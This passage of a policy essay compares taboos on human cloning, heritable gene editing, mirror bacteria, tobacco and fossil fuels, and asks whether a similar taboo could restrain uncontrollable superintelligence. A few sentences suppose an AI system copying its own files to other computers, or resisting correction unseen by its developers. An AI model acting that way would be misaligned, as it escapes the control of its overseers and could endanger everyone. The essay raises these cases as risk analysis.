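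None of these people had a working method. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning research before it succeeded with human embryos in 2013, and it did not try to start a pregnancy. In 2018 a Chinese group reported two live monkeys from about 80 cloned embryos. So human reproductive cloning began to look feasible just as the announcements stopped. The laws had hardly changed in the meantime, and many countries had never passed one, so law alone does not explain why the announcements stopped.

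Greely considers other explanations but finds none satisfying. Researchers found a simpler way to make a patient's own stem cells, without an egg or embryo, which removed the main scientific reason for cloning human embryos. CRISPR let would-be pioneers edit genes, which was more exciting than copying a person. But the customers people once imagined for cloning, such as grieving parents and vain billionaires, still exist. Perhaps the only people with the skill are a few scientists who would risk their careers by trying. If so, stigma has worked by deterring a small group of experts, and it might fail if the method became easy.

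### He Jiankui's edited children

CRISPR became available as an editing tool in 2012, and in 2015 a Chinese team reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientists from several countries held a summit in Washington. The organizers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use, but they did not oppose laboratory research. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was slightly more permissive, accepting that clinical trials might one day be justified for serious diseases.

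He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus usually uses to enter cells. The babies had little to gain, since clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. His team implanted one embryo even though the editing seemed to have changed only one of its two copies of the gene.

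In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He evidently expected admiration and had prepared videos for the public. The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first praised the work as a breakthrough and then deleted the article. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment crazy, and the summit's organizers called it irresponsible. No journal published the paper on the twins. The CRISPR Journal retracted an essay on the ethics of embryo editing that He Jiankui had written without disclosing his experiment.

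His university dismissed him in January 2019. At the end of that year a Shenzhen court found that he had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The court also revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

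Fear of this treatment did not immediately deter everyone. Within a year of the announcement, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he also planned to start pregnancies with edited embryos, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The key to ethical human germline editing is ‘slow science’* (2019). Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no birth is known to have followed.

After leaving prison in 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing, at first to work on somatic treatments for muscular dystrophy. Hong Kong granted him a visa in 2023 and then cancelled it. He has since returned to embryo research, saying he will not start pregnancies, and he presents himself on social media as a pioneer. In Adler-Nissen's terms, he has moved from seeking acceptance towards treating the stigma as a badge of honour.

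### Startups, and a call to wait ten years

For several years after the trial, until 2025, hardly anyone with money proposed to repeat the experiment. In May of that year, three professional bodies that represent the makers of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT (2025), the society that led the statement, cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of useful cases and the absence of ethical agreement. The members of these bodies make a living from gene editing, so they were not rejecting the technology. They also had an interest in protecting somatic treatments from a scandal.

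A few months later the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched a company to edit embryos and named it the Manhattan Project, after the program that built the atomic bomb. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to publicly announce such plans and quoted Tie as saying, "We want to be the company that does this in the light." The company closed in March 2026 after its founders quarreled, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Tie had also announced a marriage to He Jiankui and then a separation. Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another* includes a description of him as a "scientific pariah", but Tie's association with him did not prevent Tie from launching two companies.

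Preventive, in San Francisco, is better funded, having raised $30 million. According to Fortune (2025), its investors include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Independent lists Altman as a backer too. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises higher intelligence. Some of its sympathizers want this because they fear AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organize a 2025 conference on the subject in Berkeley, told Undark that AI would probably destroy the world and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing that.

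The professional bodies repeated their call in November 2025, this time opposing what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) described as commercial efforts to normalize the practice. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August 2026. According to a summary by BioEdge (2025), one critic objects that people already favour the status quo and remember He Jiankui's experiment, so a moratorium would entrench a bias and make later agreement harder. This fairly describes how a stigma works, but it is a reason to oppose a moratorium only if heritable editing deserves a better reputation.

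Some national rules on heritable editing have tightened and others have loosened. China issued guidelines in 2024 that forbid clinical research on it. South Africa published research guidelines the same year that set out conditions for it, and lawyers disagreed about whether the country's health law allowed it. Heritable editing remained illegal in Britain and Australia in 2026, according to Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development*.

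### Five causes of restraint

Disgust is only one reason nobody is selling these procedures. It seems strongest for cloning, which UN delegates called abhorrent without first finding out whether it could be made safe. Opinion on editing depends on its purpose. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country accepted gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so these views are probably not very settled.

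A recent case helps to separate disgust from concern about harm. In November 2026 Chinese authorities fired two researchers after a child died in a trial of gene editing on patients. *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the researchers had not flagged warning signs from primate tests and had omitted the death from their paper. He Jiankui, by contrast, went to prison, although no one has reported any illness in the twins. The comparison is imperfect, because he had also forged documents and the newer case may not be over, but it suggests that people judge making an edited child more harshly than the physical harm alone would warrant.

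A second cause is medical danger, which is substantial for gene editing. CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure about the rest, and the child may pass an error on to their own children.

Demand is also weak. A couple who carry a disease gene can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but American investors don't have them in mind as customers. At the Berkeley conference, Nucleostream co-founder Max Berry drew the commercial conclusion on a slide that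 said heritable editing "is Only for Enhancement".

Funding rules slow the work down without stopping it. For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University still edited human embryos, in work published in 2026, using money from a Czech institute, a Korean fund, an American foundation and a genetic testing company.

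The last cause is control over clinics and tools. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause of roughly 100 words to its yearly spending bills that prevents the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. A single budget without the clause would let the FDA consider them. The Broad Institute, which licenses important editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. Companies have discussed going abroad, as the Raëlians did. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio has considered testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients take unapproved treatments.

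AI has few of these extra supports. Demand for more capable systems is enormous, the funding is private, and training a model doesn't require a licence, as running a clinic does. A taboo on uncontrollable superintelligence would have to rely much more on disgust and fear of harm.

### If the procedure becomes safe

Some observers think the stigma reflects immature technology and will fade as the technology improves. A decade after Dolly, BioEdge wrote that no reputable scientist would publicly endorse reproductive cloning, but predicted that most scientists in the field would support it if it became safe.

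The history of in vitro fertilization (IVF) supports this view. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly on ethical grounds, and many commentators found the idea of a test-tube baby repellent. The first was born healthy in 1978. By 2023 IVF accounted for 2.6 percent of American births, about 96,000 children.

Editing is improving too. Egli's team used base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA instead of cutting both. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains that early embryos repair a nick well and a full break badly. But most of the edited embryos were still mosaics, and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. The researchers say the method is not ready for clinics. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing expert in San Diego, told Scientific American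 that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli denies that the work opens the way to enhancement.

There are other signs that the taboo is weakening. Some scientists privately favour editing embryos but are afraid to say so, according to a reporter whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. Their silence shows that the stigma still deters people, but also that opposition may be weaker than it looks and could give way quickly once a few respected people speak up. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* warned that excited coverage of Egli's work makes editing seem safer and more inevitable than it is. As early as 2020, Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky thought that the old consensus had collapsed (*Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*).

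Cloning is the main evidence on the other side. Since Dolly, companies have begun to clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies, and the technique works in monkeys, but no startup offers to clone people. Weak demand may explain this, and the wording of the objections may also matter. The Council of Europe and the UN condemned cloning as an offence against dignity, an objection that better technique would not remove. Scientific bodies have mostly called gene editing premature, and an entrepreneur can agree and offer to do the missing research. Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). When a journalist asked Tie about enhancement, Tie answered that the technology was not ready "right now" (Genetic Literacy Project, *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*).

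A taboo on uncontrollable superintelligence would resemble the objection to heritable gene editing because it is conditional by definition. If someone could control such a system, the taboo would lapse, as it should. The danger is that a company will claim to have control before anyone can check. Berry told the Berkeley audience that with good funding someone could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months, whereas the three professional bodies estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

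### Hiding a child and hiding a model

A cloned child would be fairly easy to identify, since a DNA test could compare the child with the donor, so the Raëlians' refusal to allow tests discredited them. An edited child is harder to recognize unless someone knows which gene to examine. Embryo editing is also easy to conceal. He Jiankui needed a small team and access to fertility clinics, and Lucas Harrington, before co-founding Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

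Training a leading AI model is much more conspicuous, because it takes a large data centre, a lot of electricity and many skilled employees. Outsiders can see that a large computation is happening, but they cannot tell from this whether the resulting system would accept correction, and the company may not know either. The company could also use the model internally for months before announcing it. A taboo on training very large models would therefore be easier to enforce than one on uncontrollable models, but it would also condemn a lot of harmless work.

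The stigma against heritable gene editing survived the birth of three edited children, and perhaps even grew, because the children threatened no one else. A taboo on uncontrollable superintelligence might not survive its first violation, because the system could threaten everyone.

### The five tests

The first test is whether actors refrain from seriously considering the option. Cloning does well on this test, since Greely could not find anyone who even claimed to be trying to clone a human. Weak demand may be the reason, though. Heritable editing now fails the test because several companies have considered it and raised money.

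The secrecy around this work is mixed evidence of a taboo. He Jiankui hid the pregnancies and then publicized the births, so he probably feared being stopped more than being shamed. Today the entrepreneurs in the field are more open than the scientists. Participants at the Berkeley conference had to promise not to identify one another, and one speaker posted a photograph of the conference with two people's faces blacked out.

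The burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead with heritable editing. Even Preventive describes its goal as finding out whether editing can be safe, and all three international summits, the last in 2023, concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was not yet justified.

Third parties have punished violators, but they gave up little by doing so. China gave up the prestige of a scientific first, and journals turned down a paper that many people would have read. Through its licence terms, the Broad Institute gave up a market that barely exists yet. However, several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans or of the pregnancy before the announcement, and although some disapproved, none made what they knew public.

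The prospect of profit is only now testing the restraint on embryo editing. Nobody is known to have produced another edited child since He Jiankui's three, but until 2025 hardly any investor had offered to pay for one.

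## Mirror bacteria: scientists who renounced their own project

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of molecules that are mirror images of the ones in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, so no disaster has turned people against the idea. In December 2024, a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such a cell, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Biologists are trying to agree on this prohibition years before anyone could break it, whereas their condemnation of heritable gene editing was loudest after He Jiankui had already done it.

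### A cell in reverse

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Organisms build their DNA and RNA from right-handed units and their proteins, with few exceptions, from left-handed ones. Handedness matters because these molecules work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand.

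A bacterium made entirely of mirror-image molecules should work as well as the original, because its parts would still fit one another. Evolution could not produce one, since it would have to reverse every molecule at once, but a laboratory might. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes two routes. Researchers could learn to assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, then repeat the procedure with mirror parts. Or they could engineer a living bacterium to make mirror proteins and DNA, and convert it step by step.

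The danger is that the immune system might not recognize a mirror cell, because its molecules would fit poorly with those of other life. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Immune cells rely on cutting up an invader's proteins to recognize it, but in experiments mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and perhaps plants, even without the specialized traits that many germs need to infect a particular host. James Smith, who co-wrote the article, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that to cause harm "all a mirror bacterium needs to be able to do is grow".

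A mirror bacterium could probably also grow outdoors. Many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many other predators might be unable to eat it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that it would become an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plants and animals, including humans. Few existing antibiotics would help, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

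Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other people could remove it on purpose. Two of the article's authors estimated in Think Global Health that this would take only moderate training in molecular biology. They therefore object to making even a mirror bacterium with this safeguard, just as opponents of uncontrollable superintelligence object to building it even in a sealed data centre.

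### The warning of December 2024

Earlier warnings had achieved little. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) cites a 1992 letter to *Science*, which said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and a 2010 *Wired* article that made a similar point. Funders still treated the idea as an interesting challenge. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

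In 2024 some of the scientists who might have built mirror bacteria studied the risks themselves. The resulting article had 38 authors working in Brazil, China, India, Japan, the United States and several other countries, in fields ranging from immunology to ecology. They included the genome pioneer Craig Venter and the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* names Adamala as one of those who had worked towards a mirror cell. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

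They published a technical report of 299 pages with the article. AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, noted that the report asked funders to refuse support for mirror life and scientists to pause work on it. The article's recommendations were more detailed:

| Work | What the article recommended |
|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms | Nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards, and funders should refuse to pay |
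| A full mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Governments and others should prevent anyone from making these |
| Mirror building blocks for DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring who buys them |
| Individual mirror proteins and nucleic acids for drugs and research | No new restrictions |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most of this research should continue |
| Detection and defences | Consider open, international research that makes no mirror bacteria or key precursors |

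Unlike the general-purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, this rule makes no allowance for good intentions. It could be this strict because it did not cover the mirror molecules that people want as medicines, which last longer in the body because its enzymes cannot easily break them down. A mirror molecule cannot reproduce, so there is a natural boundary between the useful product and the dangerous one.

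### From a warning to a norm

Some of the authors formed a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to keep the discussion going, and Smith became its director. In February 2025, after a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held the first international conference on the subject that June, and meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies. The organizers planned another for Singapore in autumn 2026.

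UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization, and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist. *Mirror Life*, a 2026 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to set "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible.

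Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, went no further than adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

By February 2026, no major scientific body had put a moratorium into effect, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. Fady told Ireland that a rule against research aimed directly at mirror life should be uncontroversial, even if other limits are hard to set. That November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* to give policymakers, who were still learning the basics, a shared account of the facts.

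The scientists who issued the warning never thought that disapproval would be enough. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint had to become lasting policy, noting that the Soviet Union and South Africa had worked on biological weapons in secret after most countries banned them. RAND, a policy research organization, has considered a ban on mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, which would give the norm legal form but provide no inspectors to check compliance.

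### Is the danger overstated?

The case against mirror bacteria rests on indirect evidence, because nobody can test them without making them. In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop at the fund's request. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions rather than a consensus. One participant said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Another said natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. A third thought it premature to decide on measures to reduce the risk.

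Some researchers doubt that the immune system would be so helpless against mirror bacteria. It distinguishes the body's own cells from intruders partly by the sugar chains on their surfaces, and the handedness of these chains already varies between species, so it may already have been exposed to some unfamiliar forms. Fady accepts that this point is unsettled and wants laboratories to test it with mirror molecules, which would not require making a mirror cell. The concern about antibiotics has better support, because computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing ones would work.

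These objections make the worst case less certain, but they do less to weaken the argument for waiting. The warning is explicitly conditional, so good experiments could overturn it, and little is lost by waiting if a mirror bacterium has hardly any use. The objections would matter more if the prohibition spread to useful research.

That is most likely to happen with the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror one could make mirror proteins for medicine more easily than chemists can. It would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. At the workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could let a mixture of purified cell parts copy itself, and someone could then enclose that mixture in a membrane. Others thought major technical hurdles might remain even after a mirror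 ribosome was made. WHO describes it as a red line for only some scientists, and the *Science* article does not mention it.

Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put one into a cell. People in medicine and biotechnology worry that such limits would stifle useful work. Partly to avoid that, the UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert roundtable in January 2025, stresses the need to separate mirror components from anything that can replicate itself. But a ban on only the finished organism may come too late, because if laboratories can already make all the parts, an extremist or a curious scientist would have much less left to do.

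Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation was enough, or that it was too early for anything else. After Zakaria's team took them through scenarios in which the technology spread or governments competed to weaponize it, many decided that existing controls were inadequate.

### A prohibition that nobody has tried to break

Until recently, scientists seriously considered building mirror bacteria, and public agencies paid for early work. Now the scientists who wrote the warning against it know of nobody who is trying. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from John Glass, a synthetic biologist who co-wrote the warning and says that pretty much everyone agrees. Opinion changed quickly, but the scientists reached their view by weighing risks against benefits and have said what evidence would change their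 minds, which people who hold a mature taboo don't usually do.

Concealment does not yet provide evidence of a taboo against making mirror bacteria. The earlier projects were public, which suggests that their backers saw nothing shameful in them, and former participants discuss them openly. A secret project would be hard to notice because it might look like ordinary work on mirror drugs or synthetic cells. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reports on a possible way to detect mirror life, but the method may detect the organism only after someone has made it.

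The biggest change has been in who bears the burden of proof. In 2019 a group could win a grant to build mirror cells by promising to do it safely. Under the Asilomar statement, anyone who wants to build one must first show convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. For mirror ribosomes and other precursors, those who want limits still bear most of the burden.

Nobody has broken the agreement not to create mirror bacteria, so nobody has been punished for breaking it. Nobody has had much to gain by going ahead, either. The funders who refused to pay for the work gave up little, since they had few applicants to turn away. The researchers who renounced the project gave up the chance to be the first to create mirror bacteria, which may have mattered a good deal to them, but they were unlikely to succeed for at least a decade. The case shows that experts can agree to condemn a technology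 before it exists, but not that they would keep to the agreement if they had much to gain by breaking it.

### What frontier AI shares with mirror bacteria

Advanced AI most resembles mirror bacteria in the danger of a single violation, because the first mistake with either might be irreversible. Bacteria multiply on their own, and an AI system might be able to copy its own files to other computers, which is why some proposals would specifically limit self-replicating AI. Opponents of either technology also have to argue from theory and partial experiments, since a full test would create the thing they fear.

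Far fewer people work on mirror biology than on advanced AI. The field is so small that, according to Smith, a newcomer could become a country's leading expert on mirror life policy within weeks or months. When a few dozen scientists renounced the goal of creating mirror bacteria, they took much of the relevant expertise and prestige with them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, but they employ thousands of researchers and can replace those who leave.

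The biologists also had time to act. Researchers expect mirror bacteria to take another 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports the researchers' cost estimate of about half a billion dollars, and Smith cites a range that goes up to a billion. Nobody had built a company or a career on finishing soon. AI developers are already competing, and many expect superintelligence within years, so a campaign against it has less time and faces people already committed to building it.

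The greatest difference between mirror bacteria and superintelligence is in demand. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in a mirror organism, and even the organism's former advocates mostly wanted it to produce molecules that chemists can make in other ways. Half a billion dollars is a lot to spend on something with no market, but AI companies spend far more because each improvement brings in revenue. Biologists could renounce mirror bacteria and keep nearly all their other research, including the profitable part. An AI company that renounced uncontrollable superintelligence might also have to give up some of the models it planned to sell before reaching that point.

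## Tobacco and fossil fuels: how profitable industries lost standing

Biologists renounced mirror bacteria before anyone was making money from them, but cigarettes and fossil fuels already had rich producers and many millions of customers when campaigners began trying to stigmatize them. Cigarette companies lost most of their respectability over about half a century. Oil, gas and coal companies have faced a comparable campaign since 2012 and have lost less of theirs. Because both industries still make money, they are a better guide to what stigma could do to AI companies than germ weapons or cloning are.

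### From a health warning to a disgraced industry

In January 1964 the US surgeon general, Luther Terry, released a report by a committee that had reviewed more than 7,000 articles on smoking and disease. The committee's main conclusion was that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, according to *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The tobacco industry could not easily call the committee biased, because its trade body had been free to veto proposed members.

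Behaviour changed slowly. In 1964, 95 percent of American doctors thought smoking was hazardous, but a quarter of them smoked, according to CDC's *Reducing Tobacco Use*, a history from 2000. When four federal health officials asked Congress for stronger warnings in 1969, a congressman pointed out that all four were smokers, including the surgeon general. Total cigarette sales kept rising until the late 1970s.

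Addiction and constant advertising explain part of the delay. Cigarettes also became more affordable between 1965 and 1980. Congress shielded the industry with a 1965 law that weakened the proposed warning label and stopped other authorities from restricting cigarette advertising until mid-1969. The diseases were also slow to appear. Smoking killed an estimated 180,000 Americans in 1965 and 337,000 a year two decades later, so many people who had ignored the statistics later lost a friend or relative.

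The tobacco industry's best defence was that smokers risked only their own health, but evidence that second-hand smoke harmed others undermined that argument. In 1971 another surgeon general, Jesse Steinfeld, called for a bill of rights for nonsmokers. Arizona restricted smoking in public places in 1973, after a private citizen, Betty Carnes, campaigned for it. The strongest evidence came later. A Japanese study in 1981 found high rates of lung cancer among nonsmoking women married to smokers, and in 1986 the US National Research Council estimated that second-hand smoke raised nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer by 30 percent. By 1990, 44 states restricted smoking in some public places or workplaces.

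The National Library of Medicine's *Secondary Smoking, Individual Rights, and Public Space* suggests that the reports on second-hand smoke had more influence than the original warnings about smoking, because Americans accept risks they choose but tolerate few that others impose on them. Opponents of superintelligence also object to an imposed risk, since an uncontrollable system would endanger people who never agreed to it.

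In the 1990s attention moved from smokers to manufacturers. The heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, but leaked papers soon showed that people in the industry had known for decades that it was. States sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 the companies settled with 46 states. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and lobbying, dissolve three trade groups and publish internal documents. They also agreed to stop paying for cigarettes to appear in films, according to *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office.

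The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) keeps the documents in a public archive, which grew after the companies lost a federal racketeering case in 2006. The documents made the charge against the industry much worse, because few people will defend lying to customers about a dangerous product, even if selling it to willing adults is arguably legitimate.

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005, turned this distrust into law. Article 5.3 tells governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, and Fooks (2017) describes it as the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. The governments that had joined the convention adopted detailed advice in 2008. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* starts from an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health,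 and recommends that governments:

- meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible
- refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and draft laws from the industry
- keep its employees off health committees and treaty delegations
- stop it from publicizing its charitable work

These rules also apply to state-owned tobacco companies. They are advisory, and poor countries have adopted fewer tobacco controls than rich ones. Still, *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* credits Article 5.3 with making it increasingly hard for the industry to influence tobacco policy directly.

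### How much of the decline was stigma?

American smoking rates fell for sixty years, according to figures from Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) and Associated Press' *Glance* (2014):

| Year | Share of US adults who smoked cigarettes |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% |
| 1987 | 28.8% |
| 1998 | 24.1% |
| 2009 | 20.6% |
| 2014 | about 18% |
| 2024 | 9.9% |
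| 2025 | 9.1% |

Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, attributes the fall in smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans and public education, as well as to changes in social acceptability. These causes are hard to separate. The 1998 settlement disgraced the companies, but the law professor Richard Daynard says in the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* that its payments also forced them to raise prices.

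Alamar and Glantz (2006), in *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, tried to measure directly how social disapproval affects smoking. They built an index of disapproval from survey answers about where smoking should be allowed, then compared its effect on consumption with the effect of price. The two effects were similar in size and independent of each other. The model predicted that consumption would fall by 15 percent if the average American came to disapprove of smoking about as much as Californians did, the same drop as from a $1.17 tax increase. The estimate probably overstates the effect of disapproval, because people may also become less tolerant of smoking when fewer people around them smoke.

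*Regional Effects of Perceived Risks of Harm on Cigarette Smoking* found that among American high school seniors, a 10 percent rise in the share who thought smoking risky was associated with a 4.6 percent fall in the share who smoked daily, compared with a 2.2 percent fall for a 10 percent rise in price. This perceived risk is fear for one's own health, which is different from shame about smoking.

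Advertising bans probably explain less. From 1967, American broadcasters had to run free antismoking messages, eventually one for every three cigarette commercials. The messages may have hurt sales more than the commercials helped. The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising ended both, and tobacco companies then spent more on print advertisements, sports sponsorship and branded T-shirts.

Doctors may be the best evidence that norms mattered, because smoking had come to make them look bad at their job. They faced the same prices and advertisements as everyone else, but only 3.3 percent of them smoked by 1990–91, compared with more than a fifth of all adults. Their knowledge of the diseases does not fully explain the difference, because nurses saw the same patients and smoked considerably more.

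Health officials set out to discredit both the tobacco industry and smoking, but *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* cites findings that their measures also stigmatized the remaining smokers, including people who had tried to quit and failed.

The tobacco industry has survived by selling cigarettes to the remaining smokers and offering them other products. Global cigarette sales fell by 20 percent between 2008 and 2018. In the United States, more than 24 million adults still smoke, and the industry spends $8 billion a year on marketing cigarettes. Agaku (2026) found that 18.8 percent of American adults used some tobacco product in 2024, nearly twice the share who smoked cigarettes.

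A disgraced industry with money can also regain political access, as tobacco has in the United States, even though cigarettes have not recovered their good name. The country signed the WHO convention but never ratified it. *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* (Tahir, 2026) describes an extensive pro-tobacco agenda in the Trump administration alongside large amounts of industry money. The administration closed the CDC's smoking office, and in 2026 the FDA said it would let some companies sell vapes and nicotine pouches without the legally required licence. *US senators question Big Tobacco on lobbying related to FDA policy shift* (Rumney, 2026) reports that the FDA's decision followed pressure from the White House, donations from two large companies and a meeting between tobacco executives and the president in May. Altria, one of the donors, said the policy would help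 to replace an illegal market with a regulated one.

### Why campaigners sell oil shares

In 2012 the environmental group 350.org began asking universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies within five years. It modelled the campaign on the 1980s boycott of apartheid South Africa. Selling a share takes no money from the company, because someone else buys it, but the campaigners hoped that a respected university's public refusal to own the shares would mark the company as disreputable. Politicians, recruits and customers would then avoid it, and it would lose its social licence, meaning the public's willingness to let it operate.

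*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), an early Oxford analysis with funding from the environmental charity WWF-UK, supported this reasoning. It estimated that university endowments and public pension funds held about $12 trillion. Only 2 to 5 percent of that was in oil and gas shares, so even complete divestment would put at most $240–600 billion of shares on the market. Past campaigns had fallen far short of complete divestment. After three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely institutions had substantially divested from tobacco. Ansar and colleagues expected other investors to buy the shares quickly, with little lasting effect on prices except perhaps in coal, where there are fewer buyers.

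They thought stigma was the greater threat. A stigmatized company could lose suppliers, employees and public contracts, and investors could come to doubt its future income. They illustrated the last point with Rosneft, a Russian oil company that produced slightly more oil than ExxonMobil but was worth $88 billion in June 2013, against ExxonMobil's $407 billion. The comparison is weak, because investors distrusted Rosneft's management and had little reason to think oil shameful.

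Restrictive laws followed almost every divestment campaign that Ansar and colleagues reviewed, from apartheid to tobacco. This doesn't prove that divestment caused the laws, because public anger could have produced both.

Research suggests that shunning an industry has a modest financial effect. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. If this is because many institutions avoid them, stigma makes capital somewhat more expensive for these companies and gives higher returns to investors willing to hold their shares. Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues studied oil and gas financing in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that companies raised less money where more local institutions had pledged to divest. However, some banks in those countries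 financed more oil and gas abroad, so some of the money moved elsewhere.

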